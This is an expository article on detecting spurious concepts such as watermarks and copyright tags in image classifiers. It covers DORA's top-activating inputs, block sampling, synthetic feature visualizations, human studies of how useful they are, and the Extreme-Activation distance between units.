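# Finding spurious concepts in vision networks from the inputs that most strongly activate each unit

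## What a unit responds to, and what makes a concept spurious

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something about it, usually which of a fixed list of classes it shows. The network learns its visual features, rather than being programmed with them, as a training algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of images. Some of these features, called spurious concepts, have little to do with the classes. For example, a network may learn to detect watermarks, image borders or plain white backgrounds because they happened to accompany one class in the training images.

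In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) looked for spurious concepts by collecting the inputs that most strongly activate each unit, comparing the units' responses to those inputs with a measure called Extreme-Activation distance, and inspecting the outliers. The name stands for Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis, because the method can generate its own inputs and so needs no dataset.

### Units, channels and layers

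An image classifier processes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the outputs of earlier layers. Bykov and colleagues treat a unit as the whole computation from the image to that number. A unit is then a function $f: \mathbb{D} \to \mathbb{R}$ from the set of possible images to the real numbers, and a layer is a set $\{f_1, \dots, f_k\}$ of such functions. With this definition, one can ask which images raise a unit's activation, however deep the unit is in the network, without following the intermediate arithmetic.

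In convolutional networks, the commonest design in this literature, the units of most layers are channels. A channel slides one small filter across its input and records at every position how well the filter matches. The result is a grid of numbers, the activation map $A(x)$. Averaging over the grid's $H$ rows and $W$ columns gives the single number that the definition requires:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} A_{h,w}(x)$$

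Averaging a channel's responses over all positions discards location, so a channel that detects lettering gives much the same value whether the lettering is in a corner or in the centre. Averaging also dilutes the response to small marks, because on a 7 by 7 grid a strong response at one position contributes only 1/49 of its strength. Taking the maximum instead avoids this dilution. Either choice is used only for the analysis and does not change the network.

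The last layer has one logit unit for each class, and a final step turns the units' scores into probabilities. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 logit units. The layer just before is called the feature-extractor layer. The name comes from transfer learning, in which a developer with few images for a new task takes a network that someone else trained on ImageNet, keeps its weights fixed, and trains only a new final layer on top.

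A classifier built on a pretrained network reuses any watermark detector in the feature-extractor layer along with the useful units. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on a very large collection of X-ray scans. The classifier reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but on the more varied of the two sources of scans, it misclassified 40% of the COVID-negative scans as positive. The pretrained network had represented COVID-positive scans as similar because of text-like annotations on the images, and the new classifier inherited this flaw.

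### The horse and the carton

The classic example of a spurious concept is a photographer's copyright tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that pools hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and scores the result with a linear model. On the class "horse" the two did almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. But the network's evidence lay on the animal, while nearly all of the Fisher vector model's evidence lay in the bottom-left corner, where there was a copyright tag.

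Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model detected a horse. The neural network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag. Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language, and researchers now use the name for any model that gets right answers from the wrong cues.

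The tag is an artifact, a spurious concept that comes from how images were made or stored. Neural networks do rely on a similar artifact in ImageNet, where many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) reported these watermarks in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) measured their effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The characters give the names of carton factories or their contact persons, so Li and colleagues suspect that the correlation existed on the web before anyone assembled the dataset.

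ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, recognizes only 48% of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set, none of which has the watermark. When Li and colleagues laid a transparent Chinese watermark over every validation image, its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Larger models and more training data reduced the effect but didn't remove it. CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, probably because carton pictures on the wider web carry watermarks too. Researchers are still studying sensitivity to overlaid text. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark, pairs ImageNet classes with overlaid words that significantly lower accuracy, although its pipeline also trains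 on watermarked images to increase that sensitivity.

### Why the task decides what is spurious

The correlation between the tag and the horses was real in the PASCAL data, but it was spurious given the classifier's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and any input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

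The survey's running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the background predicts the label even in a perfectly representative sample. The background is spurious if the aim is to recognize the bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the aim is to classify by habitat, in which case the bird's features are a distraction. Other correlations come from faulty sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. These are easier to call spurious because they do not hold outside the dataset.

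The same feature can also be acceptable for one class and spurious for another. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random text to images and recorded which ImageNet classes reacted. Latin letters produced the strongest reactions in classes such as "web site" and "book jacket". Responding to text is reasonable for a detector of web pages, but harder to justify for "carton". Real boxes often have printing on them, but these watermarks lie over the photograph and are not part of the box.

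Researchers use different standards for calling a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 publications and identified four overlapping standards. In 44% of the publications, a correlation counted as spurious if it failed to generalize to new data, in 36% if it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% if it was harmful, and in 18% if a human would not use it. The horse tag is spurious by the first, second and fourth standards. Water behind a waterbird may not be spurious by the first standard as long as new photographs resemble the old ones.

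*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) restates an earlier mathematical result that two different causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will remain predictive elsewhere. Training data alone therefore cannot identify the spurious features in general. A search through a network's units can propose candidates, but deciding which ones are spurious requires knowledge from outside the training data.

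### Why unknown artifacts are hard to find

Test accuracy is a poor way to detect spurious concepts, because test images from the same source as the training images contain the same artifacts, and a model that exploits them scores well. Inspecting the images by hand is impractical at ImageNet's size, and it would not show which of their many regularities the network had learned.

Methods that put names to units face a different obstacle. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset named Broden from existing labelled collections. Its labels for objects, parts and materials apply to individual pixels, and its labels for scenes and textures apply to whole images. Bau and colleagues also gave every pixel a generated colour label. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They took the region above that level,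 $M$, and compared it with the region $L$ that carries the label of a concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the dataset. Bau and colleagues compared each unit with 1,197 concepts and called it a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. The procedure can identify a lamp detector because lamps are marked in Broden. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit whose concept is missing from Broden will not score well, however clear the concept is to a human. The procedure can therefore find a detector for an artifact such as a watermark only if someone already knew about the artifact and marked it in the dataset.

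Heatmaps require no list of concepts. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique used to discover the horse tag, starts from the score of a class and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed. Every pixel $p$ gets a share $R_p$, and the shares add up to the original score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. The map shows where the evidence was in one image. An observer has to compare many maps to find out whether the same thing happens across a class. Anders and colleagues point out that this work is tiring and that its success depends on the observer's keen eye and knowledge of the field.

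Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, automates part of the work. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heatmaps for all images of a class, shrank them to a common size, clustered them by similarity, and looked for classes whose heatmaps fell into clearly separate groups. For the Fisher vector model's horse class, this gave four groups: one for horse and rider, one for hurdles and similar surroundings, and two for the copyright tag, in upright and in wide pictures. SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use image padding to recognize aeroplanes. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the images by repeating their border pixels, which on aeroplane pictures were mostly plain blue. They had missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

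A person still has to interpret the groups. When Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, they ranked classes by how distinctly their heatmaps separated, then inspected the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. A high rank was a strong sign of an artifact, but a low rank did not rule one out. The most distinct group within a class was also not always the suspicious one. For "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most to the separation held ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the suspicious group, full of bare male torsos, ranked third of 32. Bykov and colleagues note in *DORA* that SpRAy may also miss artifacts whose shape and position vary from image to image.

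### Two assumptions, and a score for testing them

Examining units through their strongest inputs requires neither a list of concepts nor a large set of heatmaps, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the inputs that activate a unit most strongly show what it detects. This is plausible for the many networks that set negative activations to zero, because a high value then usually means that some pattern is present. The assumption is less safe for a unit that responds to several unrelated things, or for one that a watermark switches off.

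The second assumption is that units that detect artifacts look unusual compared with the units that detect features relevant to the task. A watermark has little in common with dogs or furniture, so a watermark detector should respond unusually to the inputs that most strongly activate other units. But a unit can also look unusual because it detects a rare, legitimate object, and if many units respond to the same watermark, they may all look ordinary.

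Testing either assumption requires a measure of how well a unit detects a known artifact. The usual choice is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a unit's activations are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.6 on three watermarked images, and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 on three clean ones. Of the nine possible pairs of a watermarked and a clean image, the watermarked image has the higher activation in all but one (0.6 against 0.9), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the unit's activation reliably falls when the watermark appears.

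An experiment by Anders and colleagues gives some reason for caution about the second assumption. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, trained a network on the result, and used an outlier detector on the network's activations to find the patched pictures. The AUC was barely above 0.5, the level expected by chance. In a second version, they put the patch on pictures from other classes and relabelled these as aeroplanes, and the same detector reached an AUC of 1.0. The patched pictures in the first version probably didn't stand out because they were otherwise ordinary aeroplanes. However, the detector was comparing images, not units. The case for comparing units is that a unit that responds only to the patch doesn't also respond to the aeroplane features that made the patched images look normal.

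## Collecting the inputs that excite a unit most

Comparing units by what excites them requires a set of top-activating inputs for each unit. These can be natural images picked from a dataset or synthetic images generated by optimization. Natural images are usually easier for people to interpret. Synthetic images, which DORA relies on, can show concepts that the available datasets lack.

### Sampling natural inputs in blocks

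The simplest way to find natural inputs is to run every image through the network, rank the images by the unit's activation, and keep the top $n$. Bykov and colleagues instead split the dataset into $n$ separate blocks $D_1, \dots, D_n$ of $d$ images each and keep the strongest image from each block:

$$s_t = \arg\max_{x \in D_t} f(x), \qquad t = 1, \dots, n$$

They call $d$ the depth. With $n = 100$ and $d = 500$, the procedure uses all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and returns 100 of them, each the one that activates the unit most in its group of 500. With $n = 1$ and $d = 50{,}000$, it returns only the top image overall.

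The image that activates a unit most can mislead readers about what the unit detects. In ResNet18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the validation image that most activates the "Siberian husky" logit unit belongs to a different class, "dogsled". The unit activates extremely strongly when a picture contains several dogs, as pictures of sled teams do, so someone who looked only at the top image might conclude that the unit detects sled teams. The unit also activates strongly on pictures with snowy backgrounds, which Bykov and colleagues regard as a possible spurious correlation.

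A list of the overall top $n$ only reduces this problem, because one unusual kind of picture can fill the top of the ranking. Block sampling reaches further down the ranking by repeatedly taking the strongest of $d$ randomly chosen images. If $F(a)$ is the share of images with activation at most $a$, the strongest of the $d$ images has activation at most $a$ with probability $F(a)^d$. On average, it lies a fraction $d/(d+1)$ of the way up the ranking, which is about the 98th percentile for $d = 50$ and the 99.8th for $d = 500$. The sampled images are also independent draws from a single distribution, so standard statistical results apply to their average.

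This reasoning holds only if the images are in random order. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so if the files were sorted by class and $d$ were 50, each block would contain one class. The procedure would then return one image from every class, however weakly the unit responded.

### How block size affects rare artifacts

Small blocks can hide a rare artifact. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the images carry a watermark, and that these images excite the unit more than any others. A block then returns a watermarked image whenever it contains one, which happens with probability

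$$1 - (1 - p)^d$$

The table gives the results for $p = 0.001$, or one image in a thousand.

| Block size $d$ | Chance that a block contains a watermarked image | Watermarked images expected among 50 inputs | Images needed for 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.4 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 39% | 19.7 | 25,000 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 49.7 | 250,000 |

At $d = 50$, a watermark detector's 50 inputs would include only two or three watermarked images, with an 8% chance of including none. Each of the other blocks still returns an image, even if the unit barely responds to anything in that block, so a person looking through the 50 images might see no common theme. Checking the activations as well as the images would help, because two or three values far above the rest would suggest a rare concept.

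Larger blocks require more data. The validation set is large enough for only 10 blocks of 5,000 images. For half of the blocks to contain a watermarked image, $d$ must be at least $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.999$, or about 693, which allows 72 blocks.

Each class also makes up one in a thousand images in the validation set. At $d = 50$, about 95% of blocks contain no Siberian husky, so the image that most strongly activates the husky unit usually comes from another class, perhaps a similar breed of dog. This may explain why Bykov and colleagues found that distances between units best matched human-defined similarities between classes at $d = 50$. Images from related classes help measure how similar two classes are, but they are a poor way to expose a rare watermark. Their later comparisons used 50 blocks of 200 images, and 18% of blocks that size would contain at least one of the hypothetical watermarked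 images.

### Generating synthetic inputs

A synthetic input is the solution, or an approximate solution, of the problem

$$\tilde{s} = \arg\max_{x \in \Theta} f(x)$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of images that the procedure can produce. The usual method is gradient ascent. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Gradient ascent on an input reverses the roles by fixing the weights and adjusting the image. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and moves all the pixels a short distance in the direction that raises it:

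$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Repeating this many times raises the activation, but the resulting image is seldom recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain that plain gradient ascent produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them. The patterns seem to arise partly because many networks shrink their activation maps from layer to layer, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

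DORA uses the remedies that Olah and colleagues recommend. One of them, Fourier parametrization, changes how the procedure represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, where slow waves make up the broad shapes and fast waves the fine detail. The procedure adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. Fine patterns are still possible, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so the procedure tends to reach different and more natural-looking images. Olah and colleagues also remove the correlations between colours, which they measured on the training set, so their full method uses a small amount of information from data.

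Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. A fine pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position no longer does so when the image moves by a pixel or two, but a broad shape still does.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, combine both remedies in one update rule. If $z_i$ holds the wave coefficients after $i$ steps, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform that turns them into an image, and $\tau_i$ is the random transformation for that step, then

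$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \eta \, \nabla_{z} f\big(\tau_i(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_i))\big)$$

They ran 1,000 steps for each image on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across the image. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spotted patterns. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries between objects.

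Increasing the number of steps, $m$, generally produces a more extreme activation, as increasing the block size does for natural inputs. Different starting noise can lead to different local maxima, where no small change raises the activation, so Bykov and colleagues repeat the procedure from $n$ random starts. When they varied $m$ and $n$ for ResNet18, extra steps did far more than extra images to bring the distances between units closer to human-defined similarities. They attribute this to longer runs reaching better maxima and producing more precise images. For their comparisons across networks, they used three images per unit and 500 steps.

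Repeated starts may still miss part of what a unit detects. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose synthetic image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the texture of fur. Dataset images broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details, but it can also reveal that one unit responds to several unrelated concepts, which a single image would not show.

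### When the dataset lacks the concept

Natural inputs can only show concepts that occur in the dataset, which is a serious limitation when a network's training data is secret or too large to search. Bykov and colleagues give the example of unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 version of CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images. The unit's synthetic image contains recognizable Star Wars imagery. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet images that most activate the unit show other things, and a researcher who relied on them would misidentify the concept. Text that strongly matches the unit, found with a text counterpart of feature visualization, also relates to Star Wars.

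The failure is hard to notice from the natural images alone. Every dataset has a strongest image for every unit, and a person asked to find a common theme in nine or ten pictures will often find one. Larger blocks don't help, since the formula above gives a probability of zero when $p = 0$. An artifact could be missed in the same way. A clean evaluation set contains no watermarks, so no sample from it can reveal a watermark detector.

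Synthetic images can also show spurious background features that a network associates with an object, although the images can be difficult to interpret. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied the method of Olah and colleagues to concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent a concept such as "boat". It compared vectors derived from a classifier with those derived from segmentation, which separates an object from its surroundings. The images for the classifier vectors contained more water around boats, more road around cars, and more grass or hay around horses.

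### Do the two kinds of input give the same distances?

Replacing natural inputs with synthetic ones is only useful for comparing units if the resulting distances are similar. Bykov and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 logit units of ResNet18, with 50 inputs of each kind per unit. For every pair of units $i$ and $j$, they computed the EA distance from natural inputs, $d^{\,\text{nat}}_{ij}$, and from synthetic inputs, $d^{\,\text{syn}}_{ij}$. They then took the root mean square difference over all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which for $k = 1{,}000$ is 499,500 pairs:

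$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(d^{\,\text{nat}}_{ij} - d^{\,\text{syn}}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

The error was lowest when the natural inputs came from large blocks, for every number of optimization steps tested, and it fell as the number of steps increased. Both trends make sense if synthetic inputs correspond to the extreme end of a unit's natural activations. Small blocks return images with more moderate activations, and a short optimization run stops before the activation is very high.

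The synthetic images still looked very different from photographs, but the angles used to compute the EA distance were similar in both versions. This was true even though the natural version standardizes each unit's activations across a dataset, while the synthetic version has to use raw activations. For example, the inputs for "Samoyed" and "Siberian husky" pointed in similar directions in both versions.

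This is encouraging but limited evidence for DORA. Most pairs of ImageNet classes have little in common. If both versions put those pairs at about the same distance, the average error will be low even when the versions differ on the few closely related pairs. The test also covered only the output layer, where training had assigned each unit a class. Spurious detectors in the feature-extractor layer have no assigned class, and their synthetic inputs may be less reliable.

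Large blocks agree best with synthetic inputs and are more likely to catch rare artifacts, so a researcher looking for watermarks has more reason to choose them. Blocks of 50 agree best with human-defined similarities between classes.

### What people can learn from synthetic images

Once the distances are computed, a person still has to look at the inputs of suspicious units and decide what they show. Several experiments have measured how much such images help people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. They then showed participants two new photographs and asked them to choose the one that activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

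Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with natural images. They were also faster and more confident with natural images. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing units with especially clear visualizations made no significant difference.

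The comparison may favour natural images because the test images were also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good reply for units whose concept occurs in the dataset, but it doesn't apply to units like the Star Wars unit, for which the dataset contains no suitable examples.

Olah and colleagues argue that optimizing a synthetic image also separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. A photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the face, whereas an optimized image needs to include only what raises the activation. This would help find spurious concepts, where the central question is which part of a picture activates the unit.

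Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, covering a square region in each copy. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time after seeing synthetic images, 66% to 67% after seeing natural images or other alternatives, and 60% after seeing no reference images. Synthetic images helped a little but showed no sign of the expected advantage over natural ones.

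Later work extended these results beyond GoogLeNet and exposed a weakness in natural images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Natural images helped more than synthetic ones for every network, with accuracy of about 80%. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

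In a harder version of the task, run on two of the networks, the test images came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, while the reference images stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Block sampling with blocks of 50 to 200 images returns inputs from about the same range, so a clear theme among a unit's most extreme images may not explain its response to these slightly weaker ones.

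### Whether networks process them like photographs

These experiments concern human understanding, but DORA also uses synthetic images without human involvement when it computes distances from units' activations. This use depends on whether a synthetic image activates the same units as photographs of the same concept. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on an ordinary GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They generated synthetic images for its logit units and used rank correlation to compare each layer's activations on these images with its activations on photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

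The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a synthetic cat image produced activations no more similar to those of a cat photograph than a photograph of a flower or an aeroplane did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The result matters less for DORA because DORA mostly compares units in late layers, where the similarity was higher. It also fits the agreement that Bykov and colleagues found at the output of ResNet18. But it is a reason to distrust synthetic distances in early and middle layers. Even in late layers, a synthetic image may strongly activate a unit through a pattern of earlier activations that photographs never produce.

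Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what extreme inputs can guarantee. Suppose that someone knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, together with those two values, and wants to predict its activation on any other image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no rule based only on a unit's two extreme images and their activation values can guarantee an error smaller than half the range between those values. If activations range from 0 to 10, for example, the guaranteed error can't be lower than 5. This is because, for any unit, another possible unit has the same extreme images and values but makes the rule fail at least this badly. A smaller error can be guaranteed only with strong additional assumptions about the function.

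This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave this way, and the participants who reached 82% accuracy clearly learned something from synthetic images. Similar reasoning would apply to natural top-activating inputs, which also reveal a unit's value at only a few points. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset images. To confirm a suspected watermark detector, a researcher could add watermarks to ordinary images and measure the unit's response.

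### Misleading visualizations and newer methods

Anyone who can modify a network can also make its visualizations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues showed that synthetic images can be made to display arbitrary content while the network's behaviour on natural images stays almost unchanged. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), including three researchers who had worked on DORA, did this in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* without changing the network's architecture or greatly reducing its performance. They also proposed a simple defence that worked in their tests. The risk is greatest when an auditor examines a network from a developer who has something to hide, whereas a watermark detector that a public network learned by accident involves no such deception. Switching to dataset images does not fully solve the problem, because other researchers have manipulated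 those explanations too, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

Newer methods try to make synthetic images more faithful. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, argue that maximizing activation encourages repetition, since twenty copies of a pattern can excite a unit more than a single copy. They instead record how a set of reference photographs, such as those that strongly activate the unit, distributes activations in several earlier layers. They then adjust the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution. To leave out irrelevant background, they use layer-wise relevance propagation to weight each activation by its contribution to the unit. For example, grass may often appear in pictures that activate a beak detector, but it should disappear from the visualization if it contributes nothing to the unit's activation.

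Görgün and colleagues report clearer images than earlier methods for both convolutional networks and transformers, including in a study with human participants. But their method needs reference photographs, so it is no longer data-free, and for the Star Wars unit, references from ImageNet would bring back the original problem. It also takes two to three minutes per image for units inside the network, so generating five images for each of the 512 units in ResNet18's feature-extractor layer would take about 85 to 128 hours if done one at a time.

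Synthetic inputs work less well for transformers. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) identified the six units that contributed most to a network's prediction for a photograph, then generated a synthetic image that excited those units together. If the image captured the features that drove the prediction, the network should assign it to the same class as the photograph. ResNet-18 did so 92% of the time, but a standard vision transformer only 11%.

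When Yamauchi and colleagues replaced the original units with the features of a sparse autoencoder, the transformer's figure rose to 99% and ResNet-18's fell to 80%. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Synthetic inputs for individual units thus seem well suited to the convolutional networks on which Bykov and colleagues tested DORA's watermark searches, but a similar search in a transformer may need to start from different features. Training the autoencoder also requires images, which again loses the advantage of working without data.

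## Measuring how similar two units are from their top inputs

A researcher can compare two units in a layer by checking how each responds to the other's top-activating inputs. If the units detect similar things, images that strongly activate one should also activate the other. Bykov and colleagues measure this with the Extreme-Activation (EA) distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of average activations.

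### Representation activation vectors

Let $s^i_1, \dots, s^i_n$ be the top-activating inputs of unit $f_i$, either natural or synthetic. The average activation of unit $f_j$ on these inputs is

$$\mu^i_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_j(s^i_t)$$

The superscript shows whose inputs they are, and the subscript shows which unit is responding. A representation activation vector (RAV) is a list of such averages. The pair-wise version has two entries, one for each unit:

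$$r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu^i_i \\ \mu^i_j \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu^j_i \\ \mu^j_j \end{pmatrix}$$

The first vector describes how both units respond to the inputs of $f_i$, and the second how they respond to the inputs of $f_j$. Both vectors list the response of $f_i$ first, so we can draw them as arrows on the same axes.

The layer-wise version has one entry for every unit in the layer:

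$$r_{i*} = \left(\mu^i_1, \mu^i_2, \dots, \mu^i_k\right)$$

In ResNet18, this vector has 1,000 entries for a logit unit and 512 for a unit in the feature-extractor layer. Layer-wise and pair-wise RAVs both come from one $k \times k$ table. Row $i$ is the layer-wise RAV of unit $i$, and the pair-wise RAVs of units $i$ and $j$ are the four entries where their rows and columns cross. Filling the table takes little compute once the inputs exist. With five synthetic images for each of 512 units, the network processes 2,560 images.

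The pair-wise and layer-wise versions can give different results. A unit that detects dogs' snouts and one that detects paws may barely respond to close-ups of each other's feature, so they are dissimilar in the pair-wise version. But both kinds of picture may activate many of the same dog-related units elsewhere in the layer, which would make the two units more similar in the layer-wise version.

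### From an angle to a distance

The EA distance between two units is

$$d(f_i, f_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}{2}}$$

where the cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The layer-wise distance uses $r_{i*}$ and $r_{j*}$ instead. The formula equals the sine of half the angle, so the distance rises from 0 for arrows pointing the same way to 1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions.

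Suppose each of two units has an average activation of 4 on its own inputs and 1 on the other's. The RAVs are then (4, 1) and (1, 4). Their dot product is 8 and each has length $\sqrt{17}$, so the cosine is 8/17, or about 0.47, and the distance is about 0.51. The table shows how the cosine and distance change with the response to the other unit's inputs.

| Response to the other unit's inputs | RAVs | Cosine | EA distance |
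|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as to its own | (4, 4) and (4, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| None | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Slightly negative | (4, −1) and (−1, 4) | −0.47 | 0.86 |
| Strongly negative | (4, −4) and (−4, 4) | −1 | 1 |

Unrelated units therefore have a distance of $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.707) rather than 1. Larger values mean that the inputs of one unit tend to suppress the other. Two effects can also cancel out to give 0.707. For example, with RAVs of (4, 1) and (−1, 4), one unit responds weakly to the second unit's inputs, while its own inputs suppress the second unit, so the cosine is again 0.

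Bykov and colleagues compared ResNet18's "Siberian husky" logit unit with four others to see whether these angles follow visual similarity, using 100 natural inputs for each unit. The RAVs of "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", two similar breeds of sled dog, pointed in almost the same direction. The angle was wider for "Samoyed", wider still for "tiger cat", and about 90 degrees for "aircraft carrier". They chose these classes by hand to illustrate decreasing similarity, so the comparison shows how the measure works but does not test it.

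Pair-wise distances can violate the triangle inequality, which implies that two points close to a third must be close to each other. Suppose unit B detects both snow and dogs, and its top inputs show dogs in snow. B may then be very close to both a snow unit and a dog unit, even though those two units are 0.707 apart. The layer-wise EA distance satisfies the inequality because each unit has one fixed vector, whereas a unit's pair-wise RAV changes with the unit it is compared to.

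### Why the activations need standardizing

The EA distance depends on where zero lies on each unit's scale. For example, the unrelated units with RAVs (4, 0) and (0, 4) are 0.71 apart. Adding 10 to every activation changes the RAVs to (14, 10) and (10, 14), which raises the cosine to 280/296, or about 0.95, and reduces the distance to 0.16. Each unit still responds more strongly to its own inputs than to the other's by exactly 4, but the units now look nearly identical because both have a high baseline.

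Differences in scale between units also affect the distance. For the units with RAVs (4, 1) and (1, 4), if the first unit's activations were ten times as large, the RAVs would be (40, 1) and (10, 4), and the distance would fall from 0.51 to 0.18.

For natural inputs, Bykov and colleagues prevent both problems by standardizing each unit's activations. They subtract the unit's average over an evaluation dataset and divide by its standard deviation, so 0 is an average response and 1 is one standard deviation above average. A distance of about 0.707 between two units usually means that each responds to the other's top inputs about as strongly as it does to images in general.

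DORA can't do this without a dataset, so its synthetic distance changes when a constant is added to the activations, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. This did little harm at the output of ResNet18, where the synthetic angles resembled the natural ones, but it could matter more in other layers. When a layer sets negative activations to zero, raw averages are never negative, so no cosine is below 0 and no distance exceeds 0.707. Units that suppress each other then look the same as unrelated ones.

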